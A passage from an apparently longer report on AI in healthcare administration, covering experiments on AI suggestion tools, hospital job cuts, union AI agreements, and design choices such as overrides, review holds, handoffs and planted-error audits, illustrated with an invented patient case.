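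*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found that weaker workers gained most from advice. The researchers gave some support staff a tool that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Staff worked faster and customers rated them higher, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back. These workers used the tool less than others did, so the researchers doubt that too much trust in it caused the decline. They think the tool disrupted the workers' routines as they switched between several chats.

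Alibaba's customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a person only if it doesn't solve the problem. The staff in the experiment were therefore handling the cases the chatbot hadn't solved, and the weaker ones still benefited from advice. A clinic might similarly let an agent take ordinary calls and give new schedulers a suggestion tool for the rest. But no staff in the experiment worked without the chatbot, so the results can't show what newcomers lose by missing the easy cases.

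Advice may also cause problems in the long run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top workers followed the suggestions more closely over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If experts stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have fewer good examples to learn from.

### Cuts, outsourcing and closed vacancies

Health systems cut many administrative jobs in 2025 and 2026, but the announcements rarely show how many of those jobs software replaced. Conifer Health Solutions, which handles billing for hospitals, told Texas officials that it would lay off 1,037 employees on November 2, 2026. Valley News' *Dartmouth Health cuts positions in transition to Conifer Health Solutions* (2026) reports that Conifer cited restructuring and technology initiatives, including the end of its contract with the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health. CommonSpirit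 had agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to leave the contract early and bring the billing in-house, so some of the jobs may reappear at CommonSpirit.

Dartmouth Health, in New Hampshire, is moving its medical records department to Conifer. It plans to eliminate an undisclosed number of positions around January 10, 2027, and Conifer has offered jobs to some of the staff. A records worker who isn't offered a job will take what she knows with her, such as which clinic always files its letters late.

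Trinity Health, which has 92 hospitals, moved some billing functions to an outside company and cut 10.5 percent of the positions in its billing department. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trinity Health cuts revenue cycle workforce by 10.5%*, Trinity blamed low reimbursement, staff shortages and the cost of caring for uninsured patients, and would not say how many people were affected.

Job-cut totals can also combine layoffs with closed vacancies. UPMC, a Pittsburgh-based health system and insurer, laid off 200 employees and cut 300 open positions, according to *UPMC to lay off 200 employees, cut 300 open positions* (Halleman, 2026). A few months before its records announcement, Dartmouth Health laid off 124 people and eliminated 303 vacancies. Reporting "500 jobs" cut at UPMC would overstate how many people lost their work. But closed vacancies still matter for skill, because newcomers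 might have learned the job in those posts.

Other announcements use categories too broad to count schedulers or billers. *The 5 biggest health system layoffs in 2026* (Cass, 2026) lists 761 corporate and administrative roles at Wellstar, a Georgia health system. Becker's ASC's *Hospital, health system layoffs in 2025* includes Adventist Health's restructuring of back-office services, which involved 750 employees.

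Some of automation's effect on staffing won't show up as layoffs. Lucas Taylor, an executive at the medical group Astrana Health, told TechTarget that automation lets the group handle more calls with fewer new hires than it would otherwise need. Intermountain claims that its human resources agent does the work of about 40 full-time positions, but that doesn't mean 40 jobs were lost. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the agent had resolved about 35,000 employee inquiries. If that took a year, the claim implies that each inquiry would have taken a person about two hours, which seems long.

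Agents also create work for people who supervise them. Third Way Health assigns each client a dedicated team to do this, but the team works for the vendor. A clinic that later wants to end the contract may have no employees who understand its phone lines.

The most direct claim that software replaced people concerns 12 nurses at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. They checked whether patients needed care and whether insurance covered it, which is close to a prior-authorization coordinator's work. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* reports that after they returned from a strike in February 2026, they had to start using Datavant, a program that helps send patient information to insurers. They expected to use it only until they cleared the backlog. Montefiore laid off all 12 in July. It denies that the software replaced them and calls it a nonclinical program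 for paperwork. The timing supports the nurses' suspicion but doesn't show who or what does their work now.

### What union contracts say about AI

The Montefiore nurses' union says the layoffs broke AI safeguards it won in the strike, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*. The hospital's description of Datavant suggests that such terms could be hard to enforce. If a contract protects only clinical judgment, an employer can argue that it doesn't cover a program for paperwork. Such a contract would protect clerical workers even less, since most of their work is paperwork.

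The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital have also won contract terms on AI. Clerical workers may need such terms more than nurses do. The Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* (2026) describes a study by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that medical administrative assistants are among the workers most exposed to AI. They are also less likely to have the skills or support to move to another job.

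The broadest agreement is between Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital system, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to give workers a voice in every phase of AI decisions, from choosing the problem and designing the tool to training staff and helping those whose jobs change. Under the agreement, a joint task force and local workplace teams gather employees' views. The text also refers to an existing agreement on job and income security (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2026).

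In 2026, union members ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 Kaiser employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). Random Lengths News' *UFCW Southern California Kaiser Permanente Workers Ratify New Contract* (2026) reports that one group of these contracts adds money to a trust fund for workers' education. The money could help a scheduler retrain, but only if her job is in one of the bargaining units. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes the members as nurses, technicians and other healthcare workers. Most American healthcare workers don't belong to a union.

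### A day made only of difficult cases

In a hypothetical example, ten schedulers take 600 calls a day, of which 540 are ordinary and last 4 minutes each, and 60 are difficult and last 20 minutes each. Each scheduler spends an average of 5.6 hours a day on the phone. If an AI agent takes over all the ordinary calls, the number of calls that reach staff falls by 90 percent, but staff time on the phone falls by only 64 percent, because the difficult calls still take a total of 20 hours a day.

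The clinic needs four schedulers for this, but it would keep only one if it cut staff in proportion to calls. Even with four, each scheduler would handle 15 difficult calls a day instead of 6, and the average call would last 20 minutes instead of 5.6. A manager who watched only the average call length might conclude that the staff had become much slower.

The smaller team would also train fewer people. If a fifth of the schedulers leave each year and the clinic replaces them, a team of ten gets two new schedulers a year, while a team of four gets one about every 15 months. That new scheduler has three colleagues to learn from and no routine calls to practice on.

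In a pilot at Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, an AI voice agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026) in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. If the agent mostly kept simple calls away from the nurses, their workload fell by less than that figure suggests.

Evidence on turnover is mixed and mostly indirect. In the customer-support study, fewer workers quit after they got the tool, mainly because newer workers stayed. Customers were also more polite and less likely to ask for a manager. But these workers got help with their chats and still handled the easy ones, so the result is weak evidence about turnover when easy cases are automated. Payne and colleagues linked turnover in British practices to triage, which is closer to that situation, but they didn't measure how much of the turnover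 triage caused.

Productivity targets could add to the strain when automation leaves staff with harder work. In *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-center nurses at Kaiser told The Markup that workplace monitoring and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. A scheduler with 15 difficult calls would face the same pressure if his employer kept the old target for call length.

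However, difficult work isn't necessarily more stressful. In a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, cited by Bainbridge, control system operators who ran complex processes tended to have less stress and better health, as did those with clear information and a high degree of control. Stress was higher where the process changed fast and workers often couldn't act on it directly. These were correlations in industrial work, but they suggest that a scheduler may cope well with 15 difficult calls if he can reach a doctor and move an appointment, and is more likely to quit if he can only apologize.

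## Design choices that preserve judgment

How an employer sets up the software and the work around it largely determines whether a scheduler can do more for a patient than apologize. At least ten design choices can help, but nobody seems to have tested any of them alone in a controlled trial with administrative staff. Most of the evidence comes from online experiments or from studies of hospital alerts, which interrupt doctors and nurses when a rule flags a possible problem.

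| Design choice | What it lets staff do | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Override with a short reason | Depart from the system at once on small matters | Borrowed: drug and blood pressure alerts |
| Hold before an irreversible step | Correct a mistake before it leaves the building | Borrowed: interviews with hospital clinicians |
| Handoff with the full record and a named owner | Decide from what the patient actually said | Health administration: observed, not tested |
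| Worker's own answer first | Form a view before seeing the suggestion | Borrowed: an online experiment about meals |
| Freedom to adjust an output | Correct part of it and keep the rest | Borrowed: forecasting experiments |
| Audits with planted errors | Find out whether their checks work | Borrowed: tests of AI reviewers and of experts |
| Measures that don't punish overrides | Change or pass on a case without a penalty | No direct test |
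| Override logs that change rules | Fix the rule as well as the case | Borrowed: clinical alerts |
| Staff involvement in design | Influence the options on the screen | Health administration: two coding tools, no comparison |
| Direct route to a person | Hear from patients whom the agent misjudged | Health administration: in use, not tested |

### Overrides with a short reason

A scheduler should be able to make an override without asking a supervisor if it is easy to undo and can do little harm. Suppose the software offers the knee patient a date three weeks away, and the scheduler wants to give her a slot that someone has just cancelled. He clicks "choose another date", picks "symptoms affect work" from a list of five or six reasons, and adds a few words if he likes. The booking goes through immediately, and a manager can read the reason later.

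The reasons people enter for overriding alerts are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users gave no reason for 38 percent of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43 percent. Of the reasons they typed themselves, 68 percent were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

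A list of reasons written for the task may work better. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians who overrode a blood pressure alert had to choose a reason such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". A colleague can see from that reason what should happen next, which they couldn't learn from "approved".

Letting staff override freely also lets mistakes through. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 496 overrides of warnings about drug combinations in primary care and found 158 (32 percent) inappropriate. Those decisions could cause seizures or bleeding, so they are a poor model for decisions about moving an appointment. But people also override for convenience. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of locked hospital drug cabinets, describes nurses who use the override to avoid queues and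 so skip the pharmacist's check. A scheduler might likewise use an override to finish a call sooner, and the clinic would notice only if someone read a sample of the overrides.

### A hold before an irreversible step

With a hold, the software cannot complete a step until a person approves it. This is worth the trouble when

**p·c·L > K**

where p is the chance that the step is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, L is the harm it would do and K is the cost of the review, including the delay.

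Suppose 4 percent of an agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 60 percent of the mistakes, and each review costs $4. If a wrong booking does $10 of harm, holding each booking for review prevents an average of 24 cents of harm, which is less than the review costs. Sending a patient's debt to a collection agency by mistake might do $1,000 of harm, so holding each of those actions prevents an average of $24, which is more than the review costs. Merging two charts or submitting a prior authorization request can justify a hold for the same reason.

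The coordinator would see the agent's draft next to the notes it relies on, with buttons to send, correct or keep holding it. The system must not send the draft automatically when a timer expires, because sending would then still be the default. If the coordinator is away, the case should move to a colleague, since the patient is waiting.

The evidence for limiting holds to serious steps is indirect. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with 15 clinicians at a Boston hospital, who accepted more interruption when the risk to the patient was higher. One said that false alarms were tolerable "for things that are more serious". These are opinions, but override rates at the Mayo Clinic also support limiting holds. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct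 Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted about 1,500 different interruptive alerts. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95 percent of the time and the others about 75 percent. If a clinic put a hold on every booking, its schedulers would probably learn to approve them by habit too, and a reviewer with a minute per case would have time for little else.

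### Handoffs with the full record and a named owner

A scheduler who takes over a case can judge it only from the information he receives. His screen should show the patient's own words, such as "I can't manage the stairs at work", along with what the agent has already done or promised and what it could not settle. He should be able to open the recording with one click. The case should also list one person who must act on it and the deadline for doing so.

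Hospital alerts suggest why the name matters. Clinicians sometimes write override comments as if to a colleague, but the software doesn't deliver them to anyone (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018, *Cranky comments*). *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) also found override reasons that left a decision to someone else, although other users often cannot see those reasons. In the blood pressure study, clinicians answered about 15 percent of the alerts with "remind me next visit". Postponing can be sensible, but nobody is responsible for the decision in the meantime.

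The closest evidence from health administration is the contrast between the detailed forms in Beech and the bare notes in Elm, but nobody measured which practice made fewer mistakes.

Reading a full record takes time, and staff who read the transcript of a ten-minute call could keep the next caller waiting. A summary is quicker to read, but if the agent that misunderstood the patient also writes it, it may leave out the remark that mattered. Quoting the patient directly reduces that risk.

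### The worker's own answer first

A coder who has already chosen a code may be harder to mislead with a wrong suggestion. She would enter the main diagnosis before the software showed its codes and highlighted any difference. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists in a similar way.

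*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

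| Design | Correct ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | Correct ingredient removed on all meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people still did much better without any AI on the meals where it was wrong. Forcing did not improve the overall result, probably because some people turned down good advice. By a rough calculation from the table, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 percent of the time with a plain explanation and 67 percent with a forcing design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a delay.

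Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from them on average. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

If a coder works through every chart before she sees the suggestions, the tool saves her little or no time. In the Scandinavian trial, the tool saved about two minutes on a typical long note. A hospital could ask for the coder's own answer, before showing her the suggestions, on a random tenth of charts and on the kinds of code that the tool often gets wrong. The random tenth would add about 12 seconds per chart on average. The hospital could also use her answers to check whether she is losing the skill to code alone.

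### Freedom to adjust an output

If a scheduler can only accept or ignore a no-show score, he may throw away useful information along with the mistake. If he could edit the score instead, he could lower a patient's risk from 40 percent to 15 when her dialysis no longer falls on Tuesdays, enter the reason, and have the software look for a slot again.

People are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how high school students had ranked on a math test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. When they could not change the model's predictions, 32 percent chose it, compared with 76 percent when they could move each prediction by up to 10 points.

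The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a later online experiment with the same task, 71 percent chose it when they could move its predictions by 10 points, 68 percent when they could move them by 2, and 47 percent when they could not move them at all. People who could adjust the model predicted better, mainly because more of them used it. But larger changes could do harm. In a different task, people who could overrule half of the model's predictions by any amount did no better than people who couldn't change any.

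These participants had no information about a student that the model lacked, whereas a scheduler may have just heard about a patient's dialysis. An adjustment of 2 points would make no practical difference to that patient, although it might make the scheduler feel more in control. A vendor could use a slider like this to win over staff without giving them real discretion. A better design would allow a large change when the scheduler enters a new fact and only a small one when the scheduler has a hunch.

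*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. An edit button won't do much for a worker who already accepts whatever the software proposes.

### Audits with planted errors

A hospital can test its reviewers by planting known errors in their work queue and withdrawing any they miss before a payer sees them. The audit can provide evidence that a coordinator needs more time or a better screen to use the discretion she already has, though it doesn't give her any more discretion.

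Good test errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were too basic to be useful for comparing the AI systems, and making harder ones meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A clinic could similarly create a test error by deleting the latest note from a request, such as a note that the patient's knee no longer gets stuck.

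Small errors are also harder to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos detected 29 percent of the planted errors when a rating was off by 2 points and 55 percent when it was off by 4. A clinic that plants only glaring mistakes would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It should also include correct requests that look odd in the test, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

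The results measure a team's performance more precisely than one person's. If a coordinator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. If a team catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent, but at six minutes each, those 100 requests take ten hours of staff time. If managers use the results for discipline, staff may learn to hunt for the test cases.

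### Measures that leave room for judgment

A scheduler will probably stop using overrides if his manager counts them as errors, and a vendor has little reason to transfer difficult calls to staff if the clinic pays it by containment rate (the share of calls the agent handles without staff). Managers could instead check a sample of calls and report the share of exceptions the agent recognized, the share of overrides that were right, and how many patients had to call again within a week. They should not set a target for the number of overrides, high or low.

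A high override rate can be a sign of bad software. In the Mayo data, users took no action on 99 percent of about 303,000 alerts about unverified patient medications. An expert panel explained that the alert appears if doctors open the medication list before the pharmacists have finished with it, so a manager who scolded the doctors would have blamed them for a design fault.

No study seems to have tested whether better measures improve administrative decisions. There is more evidence that bad measures cause harm, as with the hidden waiting lists in Phoenix. Reviewing calls takes staff time, and people can game the new measures too. A clinic could reduce repeat calls by making its phone line harder to reach, so a manager should read the repeat-call figure alongside the number of callers who hang up.

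### Override logs that change rules

When a coordinator overrides the same rule every week for the same reason, the clinic should probably change the rule. Otherwise she has to keep making the same correction, and when another coordinator misses the problem, the patient gets the wrong result.

In *Cranky comments*, Aaron and colleagues examined 120 alert rules at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, each of which had drawn at least 10 override comments. They found that 62 were broken and another 13 could be improved. Those 75 rules made up 27 percent of all the rules in use. One rule recommended beta blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one, because it did not count carvedilol as a beta blocker. One doctor had replied, "you are stupid". Another rule warned of low potassium when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. After the hospital group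 fixed it, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

When the researchers ranked the rules by the share of comments with irritated language, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. The number of comments did not help them find faulty rules. The team that maintains the rules now gets all the comments in a daily email, with the irritated ones highlighted.

In a similar effort, doctors, nurses and pharmacists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee volunteered to review alerts (VUMC, 2022). They examined 84 alerts, turned off 10 and changed 42, which cut interruptions by 15 percent. These results show that hospitals can repair their rules, but they don't show that patients did better afterwards.

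The cause of a problem isn't always visible in a log. When overrides of one infection alert rose sharply at Mayo in April 2023, technical staff found no fault in its logic. Interviews revealed that the hospital had ended universal masking at about that time. Someone therefore has to talk to the staff who override alerts as well as count the overrides.

For prior authorization, each rule could have an owner who must respond to repeated overrides within two weeks by changing the rule or explaining why it should stay. But a bad habit could also become a rule. If schedulers wrongly move patients who sound upset, software that copies them will do it every time.

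### Staff involvement in design

Clerks can influence a screen's design more easily before the hospital buys or builds it. They know which fields people fill with zeros and which reasons are missing from a list. Without their advice, a designer may leave "other" off the list, and a coordinator will later have to choose between wrong answers.

Both coding trials used tools that coders had helped shape. Chomutare and colleagues developed theirs with coders and clinicians over about three years, and chose to show five to seven suggestions after discussing the number with coders. Dai and colleagues report that coders in Taiwan used the new screen without AI for 20 months, and that the developers changed it in response to their comments before adding suggestions. One coder still refused to use the AI interface. Neither trial compared its tool with one designed without coders.

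A randomized trial of a clinical alert gives some support for careful design. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* compared a commercial alert about beta blockers with one built on design best practices. Clinicians dismissed 38 percent of the improved alerts outright and about 71 percent of the commercial ones. They prescribed a beta blocker after 15 of the 106 improved alerts and after none of the 59 commercial ones. The trial compared whole designs, so its results can't separate out the effect of staff involvement.

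Involving clerks in design choices takes them away from patients, and it fails if a hospital consults only their supervisors or asks for opinions after signing the contract.

### A direct route to a person

Patients need a way to reach a person when an agent misunderstands them. The agent could tell callers at the start that they can ask for a person at any time, and transfer those who ask without first checking their identity. Bills and text messages could include a phone number that staff answer. Clerks can then hear about exceptions that the agent missed.

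Astrana Health transfers patients to a person if they ask, but it has not published a comparison of results with and without this option. Patients who don't know that anything is wrong won't ask for a transfer. Third Way Health, which manages Astrana's agents, has also built tools that flag calls for staff to investigate, according to TechTarget. These tools might identify some of those patients, if they flag calls for more than failed bookings.

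If 15 percent of 1,000 daily callers ask for a person and each call takes five minutes, the clinic needs 12.5 hours of staff time a day to answer them. Without that time, those callers end up on a long hold or in a voicemail box. A callback at a stated time costs less to staff than an open line, but it may come too late for an urgent problem.

### Comparing overrides across groups of patients

A serious objection to most of these choices is that they let prejudice back in. A scheduler who can override a score can do it for people he likes. Some clerks at the English hospital trust seem to have skipped patients with foreign names. A clinic can check for this, but counting overrides is not enough.

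In an invented example, a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients. More people in group B do physical work, so more of them can't wait for the usual date.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides that gave an earlier date | 60 | 60 |
| Overrides that were right | 40 | 50 |
| Share of exceptions that staff caught | 80% | 50% |
| Share of ordinary cases that staff wrongly changed | 2.1% | 1.1% |

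Exceptions were much more likely to get an override in group A than in the other group, and so were ordinary cases, which didn't need one. The totals don't show this difference because both groups got 60 overrides.

To produce such a table, the clinic must find the exceptions that staff missed. For each group, it could draw 200 cases in which nobody overrode the system and ask two experienced schedulers to judge them without seeing names or what happened next. In this example, they would find about 2 missed exceptions in group A and 11 in group B. They should listen to the calls as well as read the records, because a scheduler who hurried a caller off the phone may not have recorded the caller's symptoms in the chart.

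The result doesn't necessarily justify banning overrides. A ban would treat the groups equally, but only by helping none of the 150 exceptions, and group B would lose 50 correct decisions. However, the 20 mistaken overrides in group A may have taken early slots that patients in group B needed. The clinic could require schedulers to ask every caller the same question, such as whether the problem stops them from working or getting around, and then repeat the comparison.

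Small clinics may need a year or more of cases to see a difference, and unreliable records of race and language will make it harder to detect. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for administrative staff, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### One patient under two designs

Mr. Novak, an invented patient, is a warehouse worker whose thighs have been getting weaker for two months. His doctor suspects an inflammatory muscle disease and orders an MRI to choose the best place for a biopsy, which is an unusual reason for the scan. Novak also owes the hospital $1,900, and his record shows a missed visit in March, although he had phoned to cancel it.

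Under a design that removes judgment, an AI agent takes a call from a patient who missed a visit. The missed visit gives him a high no-show score, so the software double-books him for a slot in four weeks. He mentions that he now has to push himself out of a chair with his arms. He uses no alarming keyword and doesn't ask for a person, so the agent ends the call without transferring him to staff.

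A week before the scan, a registrar finds that Novak's account is locked because of his debt, much as Allina's policy locked its patients' accounts, and the registrar can't unlock it. Novak borrows $1,900 from his sister, but by then the hospital has given away his slot, and the next one is three weeks later.

An agent preparing an authorization request for a scan has to choose "injury", "tumor" or "infection" as the reason. It picks "injury" because one note mentions that the patient fell on the stairs. The coordinator has a minute to review the request and sees only "criteria met", so she approves it, and the payer does too.

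After the scan, a coder correctly enters muscle weakness as the reason, and the payer refuses the claim because it doesn't match the approval. A billing agent texts Novak asking for $1,400. He replies, "They told me this was approved." The agent finds no payment date in his reply, keeps sending reminders, and after 90 days passes the debt to a collection agency. The new debt locks his account again. The hospital records the call as contained, the debt as recovered and the authorization as approved on the first attempt.

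Under a design that preserves judgment, the agent asks every caller whether the problem has got worse. Because of Novak's answer, the agent transfers him to a scheduler, whose screen shows what Novak said about the chair. The scheduler sees that the high score comes from the March visit and asks Novak about that visit. He then lowers the score, selects "patient says he cancelled", and gives Novak a slot that no other patient shares. He also asks the doctor whether the order should be urgent, and the doctor changes it.

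The registrar can see Novak's debt, but it doesn't block his visit. The screen shows that he may qualify for charity care, so the registrar refers him to a financial counselor. The hospital can't cancel his scan over the debt unless a named person decides to.

The coordinator reads the order and enters her own reason for the scan, "to plan a biopsy", before she sees the agent's draft. The draft lists "injury", so she stops it and asks the doctor to explain in a sentence why the biopsy depends on the scan. The payer refuses the request because its criteria don't mention biopsies. The doctor asks for a peer-to-peer review and gets it approved. The coordinator's override goes into the log, and after two more cases like this the clinic adds "biopsy planning" to the agent's list.

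The claim now matches the approval, and the payer covers everything except $500 of Novak's deductible. A biller keeps that amount and the old debt on hold until the counselor decides on Novak's application. If he qualifies for free care, the hospital writes off both.

This takes perhaps 45 minutes more staff time than the automated version, not counting time spent resolving the refused claim. If 5 patients in 100 need that much attention and the other 95 need one extra minute each, the clinic spends 320 extra minutes, or about 3 minutes per patient. The clinic also accepts some mistakes. The payer might have refused Novak even after the doctors talked. Novak might also have forgotten the March visit, and if he forgets the scan too, the machine will sit idle because the scheduler believed him.
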